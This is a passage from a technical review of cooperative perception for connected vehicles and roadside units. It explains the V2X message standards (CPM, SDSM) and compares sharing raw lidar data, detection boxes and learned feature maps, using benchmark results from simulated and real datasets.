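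The complete system scored 63.85 percent on DAIR-V2X, but much of that gain may come from feature sharing. A separate test on simulated data shows the boxes' contribution more clearly. Adding boxes with filtering and discounting raised AP@0.7 from 87.60 to 91.68 percent when agents sent very few features, but only from 92.95 to 92.99 percent when they sent many. The test compared this with sending no boxes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the filtering and discounting.

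### What the standard messages contain

ETSI's Collective Perception Message (CPM) gives a receiver more than a confidence score. It starts with a reference time and the sender's position. Each object must have an identifier, a measurement time and a position. The sender can add velocity, acceleration, orientation, size and class, including several possible classes with a probability for each.

Vehicles report an object's position in metres east and north of themselves. The receiver can therefore place the object without knowing the sender's heading, but any error in the heading the sender used will already have shifted the reported position.

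The sender must give an error range, at 95 percent confidence, for every value that describes position or movement. If errors follow a normal distribution, dividing the range by 1.96 gives the standard deviation, so a range of 2 metres means a variance of about 1 square metre. Senders can also include correlations between the values. With these figures, a receiver can combine detections using inverse-variance weights, a Kalman filter or covariance intersection.

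The CPM can also give each object a perception quality from 0 to 15. By default, this is the average of three ratings, rounded down. They measure the detector's confidence so far, how regularly it has detected the object, and how long ago the sender first detected it. A newly detected object with a confidence of 0.6 gets (9 + 15 + 0)/3 = 8.

ETSI's default rules exclude objects with a quality of 3 or less, but this filters out very little. Even a new detection with zero confidence gets a quality of (0 + 15 + 0)/3 = 5, so receivers still need their own filter.

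In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (J3224, 2022) sets out a service through which vehicles and roadside units share detected objects, using a format called the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM). *Intersection Safety via Infrastructure Sensor-Sharing* (2024), from 5GAA, an industry association that promotes connected driving, compares the SDSM with the CPM and a Chinese equivalent, the Sensor Sharing Message.

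The SDSM contains much the same information about objects, but speed and heading are required. For a stationary object, the sender sets the speed to zero and can mark the heading as unavailable. For both the SDSM and the CPM, 5GAA recommends leaving out heights at flat junctions to save space, but including them near bridges, where a car on the bridge and a car passing underneath could otherwise appear to be in the same place.

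### When a sender includes an object

Under ETSI's recommended settings, a vehicle decides what to send at regular intervals of between 100 milliseconds and 1 second. Roadside units can go down to 50 milliseconds. A sender reports another car or a motorcyclist if at least one of these is true:

- it has detected the object for the first time since the last decision
- the object has moved more than 4 metres since its last report
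- its speed has changed by more than 0.5 metres per second
- its direction has changed by at least 4 degrees
- a full second has passed since its last report

If the sender decides every 100 milliseconds which objects to include, a car travelling at a steady 40 mph appears in every third message, because it covers 3.6 metres in two intervals and 5.4 metres in three. A parked car appears once a second.

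The sender follows a different rule for pedestrians, cyclists and animals. It reports new ones at its next decision, and once any of them has gone unreported for half a second, it should report all of them together. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the receiver has to predict the child's position between reports.

When radio capacity is short, some senders can omit the objects that matter least. ETSI lists several ways to judge an object's importance, such as counting how many other stations have recently reported it. In *Accuracy and relevance*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two scoring functions that ranked objects more accurately than the current CPM rules. Leaving out objects that others have reported saves capacity, but it removes independent measurements that could have confirmed an object or improved the estimate of its position.

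### How a message marks empty road

If an object is missing from a message, the sender may have looked and found nothing, or it may have had no view of that spot. The CPM lets a receiver tell these cases apart because, about once a second, the sender describes the area each of its sensors covers and how reliably that sensor detects objects and empty space there.

The receiver then works out which parts of that area the reported objects hide. It draws lines from the sensor past the edges of each object and treats the space behind the object as shadow. Suppose a sensor is on a pole 8 metres high and the far end of a 4-metre-high truck is 20 metres away. The line over the top of the truck reaches the ground 40 metres from the pole, so the truck hides 20 metres of road. A sensor 2 metres up on a car's roof could not see over the truck, so the shadow would extend to the limit of the sensor's range.

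A spot counts as empty if it is inside the covered area, outside every shadow, and contains no known object. Where this simple model is wrong, the sender can define up to eight regions with their own confidence levels. This is useful for radar, for instance, which can sometimes detect a vehicle behind another one.

The receiver also has to keep data from earlier messages. A parked car may be absent from nine messages out of ten, so a receiver that used only the latest message could wrongly treat its place as empty. Each CPM that lists objects also gives the total number the sender is currently tracking, which helps the receiver detect when its own list is incomplete.

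Knowing that an agent could see a spot and detected nothing there restores some of the evidence that a detection threshold discards. In the earlier example, one report raised the probability of a pedestrian to 38 percent. Suppose a second agent with the same error rates had a clear view of the spot and reported nothing. That result is 0.4/0.95 = 0.42 times as likely if a pedestrian is there as if no one is, so the probability falls to 20 percent. If the second agent had no view of the spot, the probability should stay at 38 percent.

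### Where the messages are in use

Vehicles and roadside units already exchange simpler messages in regular traffic, but they still share lists of detected objects mostly in tests and pilot projects. In October 2026, Boban and colleagues found limited V2X deployments in different markets but none on a massive scale.

CINEA, an EU agency that funds transport projects, counts more than 2,000 connected-traffic stations in operation in Europe. It lists uses such as speed limits, advice on catching a green light, and warnings about roadworks, weather and slow vehicles. AustriaTech (2025) reports that Germany is expanding its deployment in six pilot areas, focusing on "Day-1 and Day-1.5" services. These stages of the European plan come before Day 2, which includes collective perception.

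Volkswagen has built over two million cars for Europe with direct radio links, which it uses for hazard alerts, according to its *A milestone for greater road safety*. To prepare for object lists, ETSI published *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024), which contains tests of whether different manufacturers' systems can interpret each other's collective perception messages (CPMs).

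American projects have broadcast SDSMs at test sites. Traffic Technology Today's *Augmented VRU perception for connected vehicles demonstrated at MCity* describes a University of Michigan system that located pedestrians and cyclists with video and LiDAR, then broadcast their positions as SDSMs. FHWA has used the SDSM in its research on pedestrian safety at junctions with traffic lights.

USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* describes a larger programme that awarded $60 million in autumn 2024 for V2X systems in Arizona, Texas and Utah. The first phase allows up to 18 months for design, construction and testing.

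SAE is still adding to its standards. Its report *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) sorts possible applications by the type and accuracy of the data they need. A companion to J3224 covers pedestrians and cyclists detected by roadside sensors. It had reached the final ballot, and SAE planned to publish it in August 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development*. SAE has paused a separate standard for personal safety messages because of limited radio spectrum and problems with market adoption.

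## What do machines gain by sharing learned features instead?

In feature sharing, each machine runs the first part of its detector and sends the resulting feature map. The receiver merges the maps and runs the last part of the detector once. A pedestrian with too few laser returns for a detection still changes the numbers in the map, so the receiver can use evidence that a list of boxes would leave out. Networks can also learn to compress these maps heavily. But the maps are useful only if both machines' networks encode features in the same way.

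### From points to a grid of numbers

Many experiments use the PointPillars detector, which divides the ground into small squares and treats all the lidar points above one square as a pillar. A small network turns each point into a list of numbers, using its position, the strength of its reflection and its distance from the middle of the pillar. For each place in the list, the software keeps the highest value from any point in the pillar, so every pillar gets a list of the same length, however many points it contains.

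Further layers then recompute each cell's list from its own numbers and those of nearby cells. After several layers, a cell's numbers also reflect its surroundings and can indicate, for instance, whether its points belong to the corner of a car or to a wall. The numbers at the same position in every list form a channel. One channel might have high values wherever there is an upright edge.

*HETEROPROMPT* (Maleki and Radha, 2026) divides an area of 204.8 by 102.4 metres into 512 × 256 squares, each 0.4 metres wide. Its feature map has cells twice as wide and 64 channels, so it contains 64 × 128 × 256 ≈ 2.1 million numbers. A sweep of 130,000 points with four numbers each contains 520,000. An uncompressed feature map can therefore be larger than the raw data, so sharing features saves radio capacity only if the sender compresses the map or leaves parts of it out.

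### Lining up two maps

Before merging, the receiver has to warp the sender's map into its own coordinates. For each cell u of its own grid, it works out where the same patch of ground lies in the sender's grid and copies the numbers from there:

F′(u) = F(R⁻¹(u − t))

F is the sender's map, F′ is the warped map, and R and t are the same rotation and shift as for laser points. In the earlier side-street example, the pedestrian is at (28, 4) in the receiver's coordinates. Subtracting t = (30, −8) gives (−2, 12), and undoing the 90-degree rotation gives (12, 2), which is where the second car measured the pedestrian. If cells are 0.8 metres wide, the pedestrian is 15 cells ahead of that car and 2.5 cells to its left, so the receiver averages the two nearest cells.

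The averaging blurs the map slightly. The grid also has no height axis, so this warp can correct for yaw but not for pitch or roll. A tilted drone would have to level its points before computing features.

### Maximum, attention and graph messages

The simplest way to merge maps is to keep the largest number that any agent has for each cell and channel. F-Cooper did this in 2019, and CoSDH still does. If one car has (0.2, 0.9) for a cell and another has (0.7, 0.3), the merged cell is (0.7, 0.9). Xu and colleagues chose this rule because it combines complementary information and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

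However, the maximum does not add up weak evidence. If one channel held the two cars' evidence scores from the earlier pedestrian example, their sum would pass the detection threshold but their maximum would not. With real channels, though, if one car scans the pedestrian's legs and the other scans the head and shoulders, they may produce high values in different channels, and the maximum keeps both.

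A weighted sum can favour the agent with better evidence. *Faster-HEAL* (Maleki and Radha, 2026) uses a method from an earlier system, HEAL, in which a small network scores how likely each agent's cell is to contain an object. If two agents' scores are 2 and 0, their weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12.

Attention calculates the weights by comparing the agents' features with the receiver's:

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d), F = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

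The network computes a query q from the receiver's cell, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each agent's cell, where q and kᵢ have length d. An agent whose key matches the query gets a larger weight aᵢ. V2X-ViT (2022) used attention between agents, and also between neighbouring parts of the map, which can help when maps are slightly misaligned.

V2VNet (2020) treats the agents as nodes of a graph. In each round, a network computes a message from each agent to every other agent, then updates each agent's feature map using the messages that agent receives. Unlike a weighted average, this learned update can in principle increase a value when two agents agree.

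More complex merging doesn't guarantee better detection. Xu and colleagues compared these systems on OPV2V, a simulated dataset of connected cars. At AP@0.7, F-Cooper scored 74.03 percent, V2X-ViT 89.88, V2VNet 92.44 and CoSDH 92.99. F-Cooper and CoSDH both merge maps by taking the maximum, so the merging rule cannot explain the gap between them. CoSDH probably did better partly because it merges them at three resolutions. On the real recordings of DAIR-V2X, V2VNet scored 47.39 percent, below the 55.46 percent without sharing.

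### Sending only the cells that matter

Most of a street is empty, so a sender can leave out most of its map. In Where2comm, Hu and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Each agent runs its own detector far enough to get a confidence map, which estimates how likely each cell is to contain an object.
2. The sender selects the cells with high confidence. After the first exchange, it can also favour cells where the receiver has reported low confidence.
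3. It transmits the feature lists of those cells with their coordinates.
4. The receiver puts the lists into an otherwise empty grid and merges it with its own map using attention.

Xu and colleagues point out that a receiver can have low confidence in a cell for different reasons. Another vehicle may hide the cell, or the cell may be so far away that few laser points land there. The receiver may also have a clear view of an empty road, in which case it needs no help.

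CoSDH therefore measures the receiver's need by counting laser points. The receiver builds a demand mask D, which is 1 for every cell with fewer than 4 points and 0 elsewhere. The sender builds a supply mask S, which is 1 wherever its own confidence exceeds a threshold. It then multiplies the two masks cell by cell and transmits only the cells where the product is 1:

M = D × S

For a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, the receiver has no points (D is 1) and the sender has high confidence (S is 1), so the sender transmits the cell. It transmits nothing for empty road behind the truck, where S is 0, or for a car in plain view of both agents, where D is 0.

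The sender also compresses each list with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to shorten a list and then restore it. At CoSDH's compression ratio of 16, a list of 64 numbers becomes a list of 4. Xu and colleagues added these steps one at a time on OPV2V and measured the data rate in megabits per second (Mbps) for each sender at ten messages a second:

| Step added | Data rate | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
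| None (full feature maps) | 1,155 Mbps | 92.62% |
| Channel compression | 72.19 Mbps | 92.99% |
| 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | 36.09 Mbps | 92.99% |
| Supply mask | 1.99 Mbps | 92.62% |
| Demand mask | 1.82 Mbps | 92.60% |
| Boxes as well as features | 1.97 Mbps | 92.92% |

The first five rows show a 630-fold reduction in data with almost no change in accuracy. Nearly all of that reduction comes from compression and the supply mask. The demand mask saves only 0.17 Mbps per sender, or about 0.7 Mbps for four senders. These figures count only data sent to the ego agent, which also has to transmit the demand mask. On a grid of 512 × 256 squares, one bit per square comes to 1.3 Mbps at ten masks a second. Masks with large uniform areas should compress well, but without compression this one could add more data than it saves.

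The supply threshold has a much larger effect. With features alone, a threshold of 0.02 gave the AP@0.7 of 92.60 percent shown in the table. Raising the threshold to 0.05 lowered AP@0.7 to 90.67 percent, and raising it to 0.07 lowered AP@0.7 to 87.60 percent, barely better than the 87.18 percent for ordinary box sharing. Sending the cells that the sender's detector rated as 2 to 7 percent likely to contain an object therefore added about five points to AP@0.7. Some of these cells probably lie at the edges of objects the sender had already detected, but the result also fits the earlier argument that a detection threshold discards useful weak evidence.

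Sharing less data can even improve accuracy. On V2X-Sim, another simulated dataset, CoSDH's accuracy first rose slightly as the data rate fell, which suggests that some of the omitted features had been interfering with detection.

CoSDH makes a separate decision for each pair of agents, so two senders may transmit the same patch to one receiver. *WhisperNet* (Chen, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) lets the receiver plan for the whole group instead. The senders first transmit small maps of each patch's importance. The receiver then gives each patch part of the total budget and divides it among the senders. If a patch's budget is 40 numbers and two senders rate its importance at 0.6 and 0.2, they may send 30 and 10 numbers respectively.

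WhisperNet also selects channels. In a preliminary test, the team removed nearly half of the channels without harming accuracy. In their comparison on OPV2V, WhisperNet scored 87.64 percent at AP@0.7 and CoSDH scored 83.73 percent, although CoSDH scored about 93 percent in its own paper. The gap between the two CoSDH results is larger than WhisperNet's lead, so scores from different papers can't be safely compared, even on the same dataset.

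A missing cell is as ambiguous as an object missing from a list of boxes, and the selected features do not include the coverage information that ETSI's messages provide. This matters little for detecting cars, but it matters for deciding where the road is clear.

### When the numbers mean different things

Feature sharing works best when all agents use the same trained network. If two manufacturers train the same network design from different random starting values, channel 5 may respond to upright edges in one network and to flat surfaces in the other. Each network works well alone because its later layers have learned its own channel arrangement. But a receiver that takes the maximum of the two channels compares unrelated quantities.

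Differences in sensors, cell sizes and training data make it harder for a receiver to interpret another machine's features. *PEARL* (Maleki and Radha, 2026) tested interpreters, small networks that translate a sender's features for the receiver. For one PointPillars encoder, AP@0.7 was 83.7 percent with interpreters trained on the same dataset as the encoder and 60.4 percent with interpreters trained on a different dataset. A receiver therefore needs to know more than the name of the sender's network to interpret the sender's features.

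The most direct remedy is to retrain each newcomer's encoder so that its features match the receiver's. HEAL does this, but retraining requires access to the manufacturer's network and can make the car worse at detecting objects on its own.

Manufacturers can instead leave their detectors unchanged and add adapters that translate features between networks. Translating directly between every pair of n network types takes n(n − 1) adapters, one for each direction, or 90 for ten types. Translating to and from a common representation takes only 2n, or 20.

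### Negotiating a common representation

Earlier systems chose one agent's features as the common representation. This works poorly for agents whose features are very different from the chosen ones, such as when camera features have to be converted to match LiDAR features. *NegoCollab* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network called a negotiator to create the common representation from several agents' features.

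During training, every type of encoder processes data from the same viewpoint. The negotiator estimates how useful each type's features are at each place and combines them into a common map. Each type also gets a sender network, which translates its features into the common form, and a receiver network, which translates them back. Training penalises differences between the original features and the returned ones. Each sender's output is also trained to match the common map in average values, similarities between places, and which cells contain objects. Agents don't need the negotiator after training.

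Shao and colleagues let one LiDAR type and one camera type negotiate the representation, then added a second type of each. They compared the result with two kinds of one-to-one adapter:

| Agents | No sharing, AP@0.7 | Better one-to-one adapter | NegoCollab |
|---|---|---|---|
| First LiDAR and first camera | 35.0% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| Both LiDAR types | 68.7% | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| Both camera types | 10.6% | 35.1% | 31.9% |
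| All four types | 34.2% | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| Real recordings, V2V4Real | 35.8% | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| Real recordings, DAIR-V2X | 21.9% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The first four rows are from simulated data. NegoCollab's large advantage is in the test with all four types. The better one-to-one adapter is more accurate in both pairings that include a newcomer and on both real datasets. The common representation therefore loses some accuracy but needs far fewer translators.

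How the agents choose the representation also matters. With all four types, NegoCollab scored 55.5 percent, but a version that used a designated LiDAR agent's features scored 45.7 percent. STAMP, which also uses a designated representation, scored 28.6 percent, less than the 34.2 percent without sharing.

Another weakness of a negotiated representation, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge, is that it stays fixed after training. Types added later have to fit a format designed without them, so they lose more information in translation. Renegotiating the format would require new translators for every existing type.

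### Small corrections instead of retraining

Another remedy is to correct a newcomer's features with a small learned adjustment, called a visual prompt. In Faster-HEAL, a network called an aligner first resizes the newcomer's feature map and changes its number of channels to match the receiver's. The receiver then adds the prompt, a fixed grid of numbers learned for that type of agent. Training doesn't change the newcomer's encoder or the receiver's detection head.

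A prompt for a 64 × 128 × 256 map would itself contain 2.1 million numbers. Maleki and Radha reduce this by building it from three small tables, one each for channels, height and width:

P(c, h, w) ≈ Σᵣ A(r, c) B(r, h) D(r, w), for r = 1 to R

This needs only R × (64 + 128 + 256) numbers, or 3,584 for R = 8. Raising R to 16 lowered AP@0.7 from 85.7 to 82.1 percent in their test.

In HeteroPROMPT, the prompt determines how to scale and shift the features, so the corrected map is γF + β, with γ and β computed from the prompt. It applies one correction before resizing the map and another afterwards. The next table shows AP@0.7 on simulated data as three new types join a group of LiDAR cars, along with the number of values that training has to adjust for each new type:

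| Method | Values trained per new type | After adding a camera | Then a second LiDAR | Then a second camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | – | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Boxes only | – | 59.9% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| HEAL | 1.1 to 15 million | 78.3% | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| Faster-HEAL | 113,000 | 79.7% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| HeteroPROMPT | 64,000 | 78.6% | 84.2% | 84.0% |

All three feature-sharing methods scored much higher than sharing boxes. Faster-HEAL beat HEAL by 1.2 to 1.5 points, but HEAL itself gained 3 to 6 points when Maleki and Radha retrained it with their own settings, so the evidence that Faster-HEAL needs less training is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. HeteroPROMPT trains even fewer values, but at this strict threshold it scored slightly below HEAL in two of the three steps.

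### Choosing an interpreter on the road

A receiver that stores corrections for many types of agent still has to choose the right one when it meets an unfamiliar agent. In Faster-HEAL, each agent sends an identifier for its type. Manufacturers may not want to reveal the type, and knowing it may not be enough, since the interpreter test showed that two encoders of the same type may need different corrections.

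HeteroPROMPT identifies the type from the features. It compresses the incoming map and passes it to a classifier, which identified the type correctly more than 99.99 percent of the time. But the test included only types the classifier had learned, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle an unknown type.

PEARL can also handle unknown types by choosing the stored interpreter that fits best. The receiver passes the newcomer's features through a small part of every stored interpreter, then picks the one whose result is most similar to its own features. It measures this by cosine similarity, which is how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The comparison takes 1.67 milliseconds on average, or 48.67 including the required feature processing, and happens only once per newcomer. Testing 25 interpreters at once takes about 44 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is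 a lot for a car.

For one familiar type, matching interpreters scored 13.0 points higher in AP@0.7 than the average stored interpreter on OPV2V, but only 1.5 points higher on the real DAIR-V2X recordings. For a type that no interpreter had trained on, the interpreter PEARL chose gained 5.5 points on OPV2V and 0.6 on DAIR-V2X.

PEARL can choose only from the interpreters the receiver has stored. In the test with interpreters from two datasets, average similarity was 0.875 for the good group and 0.842 for the bad one, although their accuracy differed by 23 points. Such a small gap in similarity may make it hard to set a cut-off for deciding that no stored interpreter is good enough.

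### Combining the three ways of sharing

A system can also use different messages for different purposes. CoSDH sends boxes along with its selected features and merges them by confidence. The boxes add only about 0.15 Mbps. *CoRA* (2025) also combines features with boxes. Chen and colleagues group it with Where2comm as a system in which agents first request the information they need and then send features of likely objects.

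SGCP's mix of raw points within clusters and boxes between them avoids learned features altogether, so its cars don't need matching networks. Zhang and colleagues calculate the value of a cluster by adding up, over all grid cells, how much raw data would improve on boxes:

V = Σ [f(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) − max(f(ρ₁), f(ρ₂), …)]

As before, f gives the expected accuracy at a laser point density ρ. Cars that each have only a few points on the same objects therefore gain most from joining a cluster. The method also favours cars that are likely to stay close together, and it limits clusters to four.

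Zhang and colleagues simulated a busy junction with 100 vehicles, about 20 of which could share data. SGCP's mean AP@0.7 was 69 percent, compared with 10 percent without sharing and 57 percent for FullPerception, a system in which a roadside unit schedules the transmissions. SGCP used 22.33 Mbps across the network, compared with 35.35 Mbps for FullPerception. The researchers did not test clusters without boxes or boxes without clusters, so it is unclear how much each part contributed.

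*VeriFuse* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with boxes and adds sensor evidence on request. A car and a roadside unit first exchange their detections. For each object, the system prepares up to 16 candidate boxes, including the originals, slightly shifted versions and mixtures of the two. The roadside unit then sends the part of its sensor data that shows the object. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, selects a candidate, chooses a small correction from a fixed list, or rejects the object. It cannot reject an object that the car itself detected.

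The full system requests evidence for every object the roadside unit reports, even when the boxes agree. Lin and colleagues also tested a faster version that skips the check when the boxes agree. When the roadside data were 300 milliseconds old, the full system was still slightly better than the car alone, but the faster version was slightly worse.

On DAIR-V2X, VeriFuse scored 35.7 percent at AP@0.7 on objects labelled from either viewpoint, compared with 35.1 percent for HEAL's feature sharing and 32.7 percent for ordinary box merging with NMS. VeriFuse produced 0.79 false alarms per frame, and HEAL produced 3.21. At AP@0.5, however, HEAL scored higher, with 53.5 percent to VeriFuse's 49.4. Lin and colleagues attribute this to objects that can be detected only after features are merged, which VeriFuse cannot find because it always starts from an existing box.

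VeriFuse is also too slow for immediate hazards. Its total delay averages 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels about 20 metres. Sending the data takes less time, since each frame is about 193 kilobytes and needs roughly 0.15 seconds on a 10 Mbps link.

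## Which way of sharing detects more, and does it improve driving?

In most tests without added delay, sharing raw data detects more than sharing finished detections, and the best feature-sharing methods often detect more than either. But when two roadside units pooled their data, sharing finished detection boxes worked far better than sharing raw laser points. In tests with two cars on public roads, the order of these two methods reversed when the detector was changed. Sharing improved driving in one set of road tests and one small simulation study, but these don't establish which kind helps most.

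### Simulated cars, real cars and a drone

The OPV2V scenes were simulated in CARLA, a driving simulator, using eight virtual towns and a digital copy of Culver City in Los Angeles. For *CoSDH*, Xu and colleagues tested every method with the PointPillars detector and let up to four other cars send data to the ego car. The ego car alone scored an AP@0.7 of 67.16 percent. Sharing finished boxes raised this to 87.18 percent and sharing raw data raised it to 88.98 percent, so sharing boxes gave more than nine-tenths of the gain from sharing raw data.

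Two sharing methods can have the same score but make different mistakes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, measured an AP@0.5 of 96 percent on OPV2V for both raw-data and output sharing. Yet output sharing added an average of 1.1 false detections per frame where the ego car alone had reported nothing, while raw-data sharing added almost none. False detections hardly change AP if they have lower confidence than nearly all the correct ones, but a car might still brake for them.

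In *V2V4Real*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test on real roads. A Tesla and a Ford Fusion, each with a 32-beam LiDAR, drove within 150 metres of each other around Columbus, Ohio. The two cars' LiDAR sweeps were less than 50 milliseconds apart. The team picked 67 scenes of 10 to 20 seconds and scored detection of vehicles up to 100 metres ahead of or behind the Tesla and 40 metres to either side.

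The car and drone in V2U4Real carried 128-beam scanners, and their sweeps were at most 20 milliseconds apart. The drone stayed within 100 metres of the car horizontally. Li and colleagues scored detections from 15 metres behind the car to 100 metres ahead, on a validation set and on a harder test set with denser traffic and more occlusion.

The table shows AP@0.5 and AP@0.7, in percent, for these tests and for V2X-Sim, the second simulated dataset in *CoSDH*. "No sharing" means the ego vehicle uses only its own sensor data.

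| Dataset | No sharing | Raw data | Outputs | Best feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V (simulated) | 79.8 / 67.2 | 95.1 / 89.0 | 94.7 / 87.2 | 96.8 / 93.0 |
| V2X-Sim (simulated) | 70.3 / 58.6 | 95.7 / 88.0 | 86.9 / 78.1 | 89.2 / 86.3 |
| V2V4Real (two cars) | 39.8 / 22.0 | 59.7 / 32.1 | 55.0 / 26.7 | 66.5 / 36.9 |
| V2U4Real, validation set | 27.5 / 12.8 | 51.3 / 31.0 | 43.6 / 27.7 | 56.7 / 36.6 |
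| V2U4Real, test set | 28.3 / 10.1 | 45.4 / 20.8 | 36.8 / 13.2 | 41.9 / 18.8 |

Sharing raw data scores higher than sharing outputs in every row, by 0.4 to 10 points. The comparison with feature sharing is less clear than it looks, because the last column shows the best of five to nine feature methods, while each test includes only one version of raw-data sharing and one of output sharing. For V2V4Real, the two feature scores come from different methods, CoBEVT at the 0.5 threshold and V2X-ViT at 0.7.

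A typical feature method does less well. On OPV2V, four of the nine feature methods scored below output sharing at AP@0.7. On the V2U4Real validation set, the median of the seven scored 27.33 percent at AP@0.7, slightly below output sharing's 27.74. Feature sharing therefore isn't certain to detect more than output sharing without a good method for merging the features.

Results on the V2U4Real test set also cast doubt on the usual ranking, because sharing raw data scored highest at both thresholds. Its AP@0.5 fell by 6 points from the validation set to the test set, compared with 15 points for CoAlign, the best feature method on the validation set. Li and colleagues conclude that existing feature methods still have much room to improve in complex scenes. They also used early stopping, which normally means keeping the version of each model that scores best on the validation set. If they did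 that here, the test set gives the fairer comparison.

### Lampposts around a roundabout

Sharing raw data showed its largest advantage in a network of roadside sensors. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 units on lampposts, eight around a roundabout and six along the approaches, each with a LiDAR and two cameras.

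For raw-data sharing, software combined the laser and camera data from all units into one top-down grid, and a detector ran once on that grid. For output sharing, a detector of the same design ran separately on each unit's data, and NMS merged the boxes. The next table gives AP@0.5 in percent. The last two columns cover pedestrians, cyclists and people on scooters, and the distances are to the nearest unit.

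| Condition | Vehicles, raw data | Vehicles, outputs | People, raw data | People, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weather | 99.5 | 90.8 | 61.8 | 36.4 |
| Sun | 99.6 | 91.8 | 65.4 | 42.3 |
| Heavy snow | 99.5 | 90.7 | 58.5 | 32.6 |
| 0–15 m | 100.0 | 99.4 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| 15–25 m | 99.8 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 56.7 |
| 25–35 m | 99.8 | 81.7 | 61.1 | 39.0 |
| 35–50 m | 99.2 | 75.3 | 54.8 | 26.1 |

For a vehicle within 15 metres of a unit, sharing raw data adds almost nothing because one unit's data are already enough. At 35 to 50 metres, where no unit has a close view, sharing raw data scores 24 points higher than sharing outputs. For people, the lead grows from 12 points to almost 29. Heavy snow lowers the score for people by 7 points with raw data and by 10 with outputs. These results fit the earlier argument that detection thresholds discard weak evidence.

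The roundabout also suits raw data unusually well. The units don't move, so their relative positions need measuring only once, and they all carry the same kinds of sensor. The test didn't include feature sharing or a single unit working alone. Despite these results, the system in operation at the roundabout sends detected objects, because they take far less capacity.

### Where outputs beat raw data

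V2X-Real, another set of real recordings, adds two roadside units at an intersection to the two-car approach of V2V4Real, according to *SimBEV2X* (Mehr, Gohari and colleagues, 2026). *CooPre* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives results for four groupings of these cars and roadside units. The scores are averages over cars, pedestrians and trucks at IoU thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, which are looser than the 0.5 and 0.7 used above.

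| Who shares | LiDARs | No sharing | Raw data | Outputs | Best feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles only | matching | 43.9 / 37.8 | 51.0 / 44.3 | 44.4 / 38.3 | 55.5 / 48.6 |
| Both types, vehicle as ego | mixed | 41.9 / 34.9 | 47.2 / 40.8 | 46.5 / 37.9 | 56.1 / 48.5 |
| Both types, roadside unit as ego | mixed | 45.8 / 38.2 | 56.2 / 46.4 | 62.8 / 52.6 | 68.5 / 60.6 |
| Roadside units only | mixed | 56.6 / 47.6 | 58.9 / 49.4 | 70.4 / 60.2 | 71.3 / 63.2 |

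In the last row, adding the second unit's point cloud raised the score at the 0.3 threshold by only 2.3 points, while adding its boxes raised it by 13.8. The boxes came from that same point cloud, so it clearly contained useful information that the detector failed to use when it ran on the merged cloud.

This is clearest for pedestrians. Between roadside units, average precision for pedestrians (AP@0.3) was 49.2 percent without sharing, 51.9 percent with raw data and 67.3 percent with finished detections. At the roundabout, by contrast, pedestrians and cyclists had gained the most from raw data.

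Zhao and colleagues also repeated the V2V4Real test with a detector called SECOND in place of PointPillars, and sharing outputs scored higher than sharing raw data. Sharing outputs scored 69.9 percent at AP@0.5 and 40.2 percent at AP@0.7, while sharing raw data scored 66.7 and 34.5 percent. The Tesla alone scored 52.6 and 36.2 percent, so sharing raw data improved detection considerably at the looser threshold (AP@0.5) but slightly worsened it at the stricter one (AP@0.7).

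Tracking gave a mixed result even with the original detector. A common score is multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false alarms + identity switches) / real objects

An identity switch occurs when a tracker gives one vehicle's identity to another. MOTA depends on how confident a detection must be to count, so researchers also average it over many confidence cut-offs to get AMOTA. In the V2V4Real tests, Xu and colleagues found an AMOTA of 29.28 percent when vehicles shared outputs and 26.19 percent when they shared raw data. The tracker also followed 45 percent of vehicles for most of their paths with outputs, compared with 41 percent with raw data. However, raw data scored slightly higher on plain MOTA, at 60.87 percent compared with 59.89 percent.

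One possible reason is that AP scores each frame separately, while a tracker also needs detections of the same vehicle in successive frames. A method that finds slightly fewer vehicles but does so consistently could therefore produce better tracks. The V2V4Real results don't test this explanation, and sharing outputs had no such advantage with the car and drone, where raw data had an AMOTA of 19.22 percent and outputs had 14.82 percent. The best feature method beat both in each of these tracking tests.

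### Why the order changes

The choice of detector has the clearest effect. SECOND divides space into small 3D cells, which keep more detail about height than the pillars in PointPillars. On V2V4Real, SECOND's AP@0.7 scores were higher than PointPillars' by 14.2 points without sharing, 13.5 points with shared outputs and only 2.4 points with shared raw data.

The gain for outputs makes sense, because they come from single-car detectors, so any improvement in those detectors carries over almost in full. The small gain for raw data is harder to explain. The two teams may also have trained their models differently, so the detector may not be the only cause. Still, a ranking that changes with the detector is weak evidence that sharing either raw data or outputs is better in general.

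Other results suggest that the detector and training matter more than which of these two ways of sharing is used. In V2X-Real's mixed group with a vehicle as ego, sharing raw data scored 2.9 points higher at AP@0.5 than sharing outputs. In the same setting, Zhao and colleagues found that AttFuse, a feature-sharing method that uses attention between agents, scored 33.8 percent with the PointPillars detector and 48.5 percent with SECOND.

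They then pretrained the network without labels by hiding the points in 70 percent of the occupied grid cells of merged point clouds and training it to reconstruct them. This raised AttFuse's score from 48.5 to 52.2 percent without changing what the agents sent.

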